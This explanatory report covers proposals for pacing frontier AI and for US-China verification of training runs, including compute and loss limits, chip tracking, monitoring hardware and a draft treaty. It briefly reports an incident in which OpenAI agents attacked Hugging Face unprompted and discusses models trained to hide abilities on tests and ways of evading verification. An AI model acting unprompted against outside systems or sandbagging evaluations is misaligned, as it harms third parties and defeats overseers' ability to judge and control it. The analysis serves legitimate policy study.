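
In October, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Because Moonshot later published the weights, American researchers can repeat the test, although they cannot confirm what the company removed. The score was still far above the previous model's 33%, and users could train some of the missing skills back in. Moonshot showed some concern for safety by accepting a small loss in capability to make misuse harder, but it did not slow its AI development.

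### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They were concerned that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

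Two months later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The paper cites faster progress because AI is helping to build AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He calls the evaluators the key to making any commitment verifiable. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe while training continues.

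On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, audits and the speed of self-improvement. Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, but the limits are still undefined. OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this weakened its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

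Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given up the race. Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but argues that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic called for pacing while it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can gain from rules that slow everyone equally. That motive makes Anthropic's proposals less of a sacrifice and so weaker evidence of its intentions, though it would not make the proposals bad.

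### Can a company signal for a country?

American companies are in one respect the right ones to give the signal, because they build the country's frontier models. If all of them slowed down, the United States would have slowed down, whatever its president said. A Chinese official might reasonably give more weight to a delayed training run at Anthropic than to a speech by Trump.

But one company's restraint does not bind the others. If Anthropic waits six weeks, OpenAI, Google or Meta can use the time to catch up, and the American frontier may advance almost as fast as before. American companies may also break competition law if they agree among themselves to slow down, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support.

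The US government has so far given limited support. On 29 September it obtained a voluntary safety commitment from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Görgen describes it as "morally binding", with audits left to the companies' own boards and no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". A foreign government could not tell from the commitment or Trump's remark whether the US government would stop a company that decided to speed up.

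Beijing also has reasons to doubt Anthropic. CFR cites reports that the company placed about six engineers at the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Anthropic has argued publicly that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei supports stricter chip controls, and wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". To a Chinese reader, that could sound like a request that China stay behind. An American slowdown would be more convincing to China if it put some of that lead at risk, but it would then have less support in Washington.

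A Chinese company such as Moonshot or Alibaba would face a different problem if it delayed a model. Americans might suspect that it lacked chips, or assume that the party had ordered the delay. They would learn more about the government's wishes from an ordered delay, but Beijing could cancel the order as easily as it gave it.

A company's step is stronger evidence about its country when the government requires it. Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, demanded that the United States investigate its own AI companies and have them audited by third parties before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of this demand, but its evidence is weak. It cites investigations by American states, while the federal testing framework remains secret. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier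 models, but only from January 2028.

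## How could one country check what AI the other is training?

With enough access, American and Chinese inspectors could count the AI chips in each other's data centers today. It would be much harder for them to learn what those chips compute without seeing companies' secret models, data and code. Researchers have designed tools to do this, but few are ready to use. How much an inspector needs to see depends on what an agreement limits. Compute is the easiest thing to check, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

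### What a limit could apply to

A limit on compute would cap the number of arithmetic operations used in one training run. Outsiders can check compliance fairly easily because chips are physical objects, few factories make them, and each chip can do only so many operations a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, uses such a cap as one of its main examples and treats the size of a run as a proxy for risk. That proxy becomes less reliable as companies learn to train better models with less compute.

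A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly. The two governments might agree that no company may release a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus. But a test shows only what the testers got a model to do, so a company that wanted to hide an ability could train the model to fail. Scher and Thiergart add that testers would need proof that they had received the right model, and that the science of testing is still young. Testing also comes late, because a company has to at least partly train a model before anyone can test it.

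A limit could also apply to research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They look for a definition that companies can't evade by relabeling their work and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. They exempt some work because counting everything an AI company does, though simplest, would also restrict safety research and the public's use of existing models. In doubtful cases, they count a project as capabilities research. An inspector would need to know the purpose of each large experiment, which a company would be especially reluctant to reveal to a rival.

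Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic reports these figures itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. During pretraining, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its score, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of the following quantity over all the tokens in a test text:

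−ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that scores 0.8 typically gives the right token a probability of about 45%, and one that scores 0.7 gives it about 50%.

OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a fixed set of unseen text from its own code. Lower scores are better, and they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then.

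*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when scores fall to about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be. At the recent pace, a model scoring 0.8 would have a successor scoring 0.7 in less than eight months. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The essay does not name the first limit or a date.

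Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit would catch a company that trained a much better model on the same chips. But according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave well. That stage can have a large effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

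Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made until late 2025. Lorica reports that Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

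Companies could also manipulate the score. They normally want their models to look good, but a limit would give them a reason to make the models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never writes the letter "z". It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but they might need to read the company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as one part of a wider agreement, if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

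Even honest companies can get scores that are hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a document, but one company splits the document into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their scores, measured as loss per token, are 0.80 and 0.67. A rule against scores below 0.70 would
 rule out the second model, although it predicts the text no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of this difference. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff called the adjustment easy, but warns that the companies a rule hurts are left to argue for changing it.

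Pachocki addressed the proposal to companies, not governments. If the United States and China adopted it, American researchers could measure the loss of many Chinese models themselves, but Chinese researchers would mostly have to rely on American companies' figures.

### The arithmetic of a large training run

Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the level above which Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report a training run. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations is a more realistic figure. A run at the limit then needs:

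10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. A company could finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. Each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 33,000 American homes.

The number of chips depends on their quality. China would need about 58,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for the same run, while a company using Nvidia's B300s would need less than half of the 29,000. Other changes can make a run much easier or harder to notice:

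| Case | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Ten times as many operations | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| The same run spread over 300 days | 9,600 | 14 megawatts |
| Better algorithms cut the operations needed to a ninth | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| The original run split equally among six sites | 4,800 at each site | 7 megawatts at each site |

Better algorithms are the biggest problem for a compute cap. If companies learned each year to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, then after two years they could build the model that the cap was meant to prevent with a ninth of the permitted compute, as in the fourth row. The governments could lower the cap every year, but they would then have to look for smaller and smaller training runs.

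A company could also hide a training run by splitting it among several sites, so that each looks modest. It would still need at least as many chips in total, and probably more, because distant chips take longer to exchange results. If the delays reduced the chips' useful work by a fifth, the company would need about 36,000 chips instead of 29,000. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping track of chips rather than searching for secret buildings. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could together do a large run.

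Outside estimates of China's chips are far too uncertain to reveal the example run. Epoch AI's middle estimate implies that China had compute equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would have used less than 1.5% of it. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggled compute alone is about 45 times the compute the run would use.

### Six layers of verification

The most detailed design for inspections comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper whose authors include several researchers at RAND. They divide the task into two questions: whether the computing that a country declares took place as described, and whether it is doing any that it has not declared. They then describe six largely independent "layers" of evidence:

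- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- each country's own intelligence services

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, and that combining them would compensate for weak points. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. In practice the failures might be related, since a government that controlled a secret site could try to defeat all three methods at once.

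The table below also covers the simpler methods. Its judgments of how ready each method is come from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart, who assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat.

| Method | What it can prove | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | The size and location of data centers | Inspectors could count now; remote checks need more secure chips |
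| Satellite images and outside power data | That a large facility exists and is running | Little that a rival cannot already see | Available now, as a supplement |
| On-site inspection | That a site matches its declaration | Building layout, security measures, perhaps customers | Possible now, with access |
| Devices that record chip activity | What known chips have computed | Models, data and code, if a device leaks | Under two years of work for one design; mostly longer |
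| Re-running samples | That declared computing took place | Models, data and code, unless both sides trust the facility | Needs further research and a trusted facility |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any violation, including a hidden site | Whatever the staff know | Nearly ready, but of unknown effectiveness |

### Counting chips

An inspector could follow each new chip from the factory to a data center and check later that it was still there. For chips already in use, each country would declare what it had, and inspectors would compare the declaration with factory records and what they found on site. Scher and Thiergart consider this practical because AI chips come from a narrow supply chain. The United States would know a good deal about chips from Nvidia, but it would need access to Chinese factories or their records to count Huawei's.

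Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometers. The owner would reveal only the chip's approximate location. But if someone extracted the key, a computer near the server could answer while the real chip was in another country. Such checks would require new chips, or an extra processor beside existing ones, that resist tampering better than today's chips do.

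Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are being used for. To address this, both reports propose a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting. A data center with 50,000 chips has five million chip-days available in 100 days. If inspectors confirm that three million of them went to permitted work, two million remain unexplained, which is too few for the 2.9-million-chip-day run in the example above. Two such data centers would together have four million unexplained chip-days, enough for a violation. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-days across the whole country.

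### Satellites, power data and intelligence

Satellites can photograph a large data center, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation. Grid records, if a rival can get them, may show how much power the site draws. Neither source can reliably show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A site drawing 40 megawatts, the scale of the example run, might attract attention, but a factory or an ordinary cloud data center can draw as much. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers.

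Power meters inside a data center would provide more detail. Training a model and using it to answer questions can produce different patterns of power use, and the total power used gives an upper limit on how much computing the chips could have done. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that the readings could identify a particular activity if the operator was trying to disguise it. Inspectors would have a better chance if they could briefly see the code, because they could then record the pattern of a known activity and compare later readings with it.

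Intelligence services can also gather evidence from intercepted messages, hacked files and human sources without the rival's permission, but this evidence is hard to share. If one Chinese engineer were Washington's only source for accusing Beijing of a secret training run, Washington could not prove the accusation without endangering the engineer, and a third country would have little way to judge who was right. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop better ways to monitor compute from outside.

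### Inspectors inside data centers

Inspectors could start without new technology by counting chips, installing cameras to make sure no one removes any, and returning for further visits. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. But the host country would have to let foreigners into buildings that may also hold its companies' best models or its government's data.

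Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. At two bytes per correction, one complete set for a model with a trillion weights takes up about two trillion bytes, while a written answer of a few pages takes up only several thousand. A data center could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions but would be of little use for training a large model together.

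Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But the restriction works better for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems. Generating attempts, like answering users' questions, needs less communication between chips. Researchers are also looking for ways to train models over slower connections, so inspectors would have to review the limit regularly.

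### Devices that record chip activity

A chip's built-in security features could record what it does. Secure boot checks that the chip starts with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while the chip processes it. Together they could produce a record that inspectors trust without revealing the model. Baker and colleagues expect such features to give the clearest view of a chip's activity in the long run, but both countries would have to trust the chip's maker. China might suspect a hidden flaw in an Nvidia chip, as the United States might in a Huawei chip.

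Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both countries could examine them before installation. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the activity the company declared. Another design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secure processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone opened the case, the device could destroy the chip.

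In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need less than two years of work to design and test one version of FlexHEG, which they could then add to existing chips. IFP wrote in 2026 that neither this kind of technology nor the alternatives were mature. Installing devices in thousands of servers and checking each one for tampering would take more time. Baker and colleagues note that the most powerful network taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

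The devices could create new dangers. A hidden fault in a tap might let a rival copy a company's model, which could be worth far more than the information the inspectors wanted. A device that could block forbidden work could also let one government switch off another's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve such an action.

Protected hardware could also help check limits on capability. A company could load its model into a secure part of a chip that runs only a test both sides have approved. Inspectors would receive the score and proof that the weights matched those of the model the company was using elsewhere, but not the weights themselves. Basic versions are close to practical, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable government. The method would confirm that inspectors had tested the right model,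 but the test could still miss dangerous abilities.

### Re-running part of a computation

A company can save a copy of its model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data it used in each interval. It would have to finalize this record before learning which interval will be checked. An inspector can then choose one interval at random, repeat the declared training from the earlier copy, and see whether the result matches the later copy. If it does not, the record of that interval is wrong.

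A small sample can reveal a lot of cheating. If a company had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 50 of them at random would catch at least one false interval about 92% of the time. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would fall to about 39%. For a run with 1,000 intervals, checking 50 would take roughly 5% of the original compute.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Chips round numbers, and when thousands of them add the same numbers in a different order, they can get slightly different results. Inspectors have to allow for such differences without accepting deliberate ones. Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem how to recognize code and data designed to make a false record pass the check.

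Re-running requires more sensitive information than any other method, because the inspector's computer needs the model, data and code. Both reports therefore propose a separate, mutually trusted facility that would repeat the work and reveal only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since each country would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the facility. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run was real, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to find out whether other chips were being used for something else.

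### Interviews and whistleblowers

Training a frontier model takes engineers, data center staff and managers, and any of them could report a violation. They may know about a hidden site or a false purchase record that monitoring devices would miss. An agreement could set up a confidential channel for employees, protect those who use it, and let inspectors interview staff separately and compare their answers. These steps need little technology and have precedents, so governments could prepare them sooner than chip-based methods.

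The chance that someone reports a secret training run would depend on how many people knew about it and how loyal they were. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each person who knew had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 87% with 200 people but only about 18% with 20. As AI does more of the work of research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would make this method weaker.

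Employees also face different risks in the two countries. An American engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a secret program could face prosecution, and a Chinese engineer who informed the United States could expect harsher punishment. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from state pressure, but no program could protect everyone's family and career. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. An engineer who knows about a violation usually knows how the model works, so reporting it may also leak secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a private channel with a narrow scope.

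### What these methods cover poorly

Baker and colleagues limit their design to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. This spares universities and small companies from inspection, but leaves out smaller projects that might still be dangerous. A cap on pretraining alone would not cover later work to improve an existing model. That work is harder to detect than building a model from scratch, partly because it can take less compute and partly because some of it resembles ordinary use.

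New training methods are even harder to monitor, because researchers can discover them through small experiments and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused methods would build up during a pause in large training runs, so a company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could catch up quickly. They favor restricting research on training methods as well as large runs. Inspectors would then have to classify thousands of experiments, many of them too small to show up in chip records.

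Verification is also weak for the running of finished models. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would have to know where every copy is, and suggest preventing the weights from leaving a closely monitored data center. This would not work for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An agreement on training therefore could not control most uses of Chinese models already public, or of stolen American ones.

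### Prototypes and tests in late 2026

Some of the parts needed for verification already exist as ordinary products. Nvidia sells chips with Confidential Computing, and data centers measure their power use. But IFP judges that none of the verification technologies built on such parts is mature. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, even by what it calls optimistic measures.

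Experimenting with the hardware is also expensive. According to IFP, a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP proposes shared test facilities, prizes, and a data center designed for verification from the start. It also suggests a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their computing and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. The contest's clusters could draw less than one megawatt, enough for about 700 of the chips in the earlier example. A successful test would not show whether the tools work at a site with 40 times as many chips.

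METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the most relevant real inspection so far, which used no special hardware. METR, an American evaluator, received extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that might help other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on the removals.

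The assessment shows that outsiders can examine a frontier company's work when the company cooperates. It is a weaker precedent for an agreement with China, because a Chinese official reading the published version would have to trust an American evaluator's judgment without seeing much of the basis for it.

These gaps affect what the two countries could agree on now. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that if governments agreed now to pause training, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check that the centers stayed off. The author claims no expertise and relied heavily on AI for the research, but IFP also expects that a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or shutdowns. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a building has no power than to confirm that its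 chips are doing only permitted work. Better tools would let data centers keep serving hospitals, businesses and other users while the limit on training remained in force.

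## Why might either government refuse inspection, or cheat?

Even a government that meant to keep an AI agreement might refuse inspection. Foreign inspectors could learn its military and commercial secrets, and the limit they enforced could end the United States' lead or keep China in second place. Careful drafting would ease many of these worries. The temptation to cheat is harder to remove, because it grows with what a country expects to gain, and some people expect the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage.

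### What inspectors might learn

A data center may train a company's next model in one hall and process satellite images for the military in another. Chinese inspectors in an American data center could learn which buildings would matter most in a war and how the company protects them. If they also checked training runs, they might see the code and data that make the company's models better than its competitors'. American inspectors in China would have the same opportunities.

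The United States and the Soviet Union had similar fears about their missiles. Under START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged the weapons' locations and site diagrams in a classified side agreement. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could likewise begin by counting chips. Scher and colleagues want countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would give inspectors less reason to enter a building that holds anything else.

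Training runs are harder to inspect than missiles. A Soviet inspector could not take an American missile home, but an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model. Both countries' armed forces would also ask for exempt sites, which would be the obvious places to hide a forbidden run. Inspectors could tolerate a few exemptions if they knew how many chips each exempt site held, because they could then work out the largest run it could hide.

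### Would a limit keep China behind?

Each government's reasons to refuse depend on what the two countries limit. If both stopped adding chips, the United States would keep its roughly sevenfold advantage in computing power, so Beijing would have reason to refuse. If they capped the size of a single training run instead, Washington would have reason to refuse, because Chinese companies could train models as large as the American ones and the extra American chips would matter much less.

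Kimmel writes that China may see proposals for a joint pause as a covert way to contain its rise. One response is to offer China more computing power if it accepts inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their oversight of frontier AI. But Belfield also proposed that the United States and its allies train the largest models in a joint project, and left agreements with adversaries to that project's last phase. A Chinese official could reasonably read the plan as an offer of chips in return for accepting American leadership. Beijing would also have to trust that a later US president would not cut off the chips.

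Recent American policy gives China little reason to accept inspection. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries. Data centers worldwide now need an American license to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a license, because American officials think chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China.

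The Commerce Department said the rule would keep companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers abroad. The department exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which it did not consider the same threat to national security, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The exemption supports the American claim that the rule is about security. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" that harmed Chinese companies and went against the two countries' common understandings.

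A Chinese company that trains its models in Malaysia loses the same computing power whether the US controls are meant for security or containment. For an agreement, the motive matters less than whether China could do anything to get the controls relaxed. If Washington would keep them however well China behaved, China would gain nothing by accepting inspectors. If Washington offered to lift a particular control in return for a specified inspection, Beijing could test the offer. The people who would have to make such an offer are already involved in the dispute. According to The Korea Times, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and the Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China.

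### Suspicion of hardware and of talks

Many verification methods would put a device on or beside each AI chip, and the inspected country would have to trust that the device did nothing beyond verification. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors" that would let someone track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied that they did. American lawmakers had recently proposed that exported chips report their location, so the Chinese concern had some basis even if the H20 had no backdoors. The United States has long had similar suspicions about Huawei's equipment.

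Joint design would help, and so would random checks. Suppose American engineers delivered 100 monitoring devices and Chinese engineers chose ten to take apart. If ten of the 100 had a hidden fault, the Chinese engineers would pick at least one faulty device about two-thirds of the time. They would still have to recognize the fault. A flaw in the shared design would be in every device, so picking more of them would not help.

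Kimmel writes that American critics also suspect Beijing of using long negotiations to delay changes it does not want, while giving up very little. He adds that either government might want to talk without acting, for example to look responsible or to have something to announce after a summit. But talks delay the United States only if it holds back while they continue, and the November rule shows that it has not. Washington could also ask for small steps that are useful even if the talks later fail, such as an exchange of incident reports. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic negotiations, so that the AI talks do not depend on settling them. Beijing may not accept that separation, since the controls are its main complaint about American AI policy.

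### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

The United States and China have already made a promise about hacking that neither could easily check. In September 2015, while American officials were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", not spying for national security.

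The evidence on compliance with the pledge is mixed. In October 2015 the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the pledge. In June 2016 another security company, FireEye, reported that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But it said the decline began in mid-2014, a year before the pledge, and suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and American legal action against Chinese hackers. The pledge may have reinforced a decline already under way.

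By late 2018, American officials were openly saying that China had broken its promise. That December, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and others, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

The pledge's wording made such disputes hard to settle. A Chinese intelligence officer who stole an American jet engine design would have broken the pledge if the theft was meant to help a Chinese company sell airliners, but not if the design was meant for fighter aircraft. The stolen file would be the same either way, and a state-owned company might make both kinds of aircraft. To prove a violation, American investigators would have needed the officer's orders or evidence that the company had received the file, and publishing either could have exposed American spies. There was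 no neutral body to decide, and the pledge set no penalty.

If an AI agreement banned training "with the intent of" building superintelligence, a Chinese or American company could evade the ban by saying that a very large model was for medical research. A limit on the number of training operations avoids this problem, because an inspector can measure operations without knowing the company's intent.

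### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted a full treaty along these lines. They believe that superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, so they want to halt progress toward it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. Under the draft, any training that breaks the treaty's limits without permission "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

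| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with advance notice, approved methods, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without oversight |
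| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a registered and monitored facility |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 100 days with only about 290 H100s, which is why the draft also covers small clusters. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about five years to do the same run, so a cheater would have to link many small clusters or wait years.

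Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and register them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. The United States and China would each verify compliance through their own intelligence services and a shared technical body. Either could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. As a last resort, a country could sabotage or bomb a project that was close to superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

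Challenge inspections need the consent of the treaty's executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness. If China vetoed an inspection, Washington could treat the veto as a sign of guilt and turn to sanctions, but it still would not know what was inside the building. A government that is complying might also use its veto to protect a military secret. Because the treaty permits military strikes, it needs a better way to distinguish such a government from one that is cheating.

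The draft also protects secrets less than it first appears to. Technical staff would have only supervised access to a company's training code and data, and inspectors could not take copies. But another article requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. Negotiators would have to decide which rule prevails, since an American company would not want its training code to reach Beijing. Each country's inspectors could also refuse to approve the other's medium-sized training runs, including harmless ones.

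Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because better algorithms would keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors had to find, until dangerous AI could be built on ordinary computers. The draft therefore bans research that makes general AI more capable, and would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They acknowledge that a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

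Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed treaty and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice, and that leaders who understood the danger would act. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller, or that AGI is far off, would have little reason to accept these terms. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter rules later.

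### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is written as a story in which the United States makes wise decisions and other countries behave as they normally would, including by trying to cheat. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

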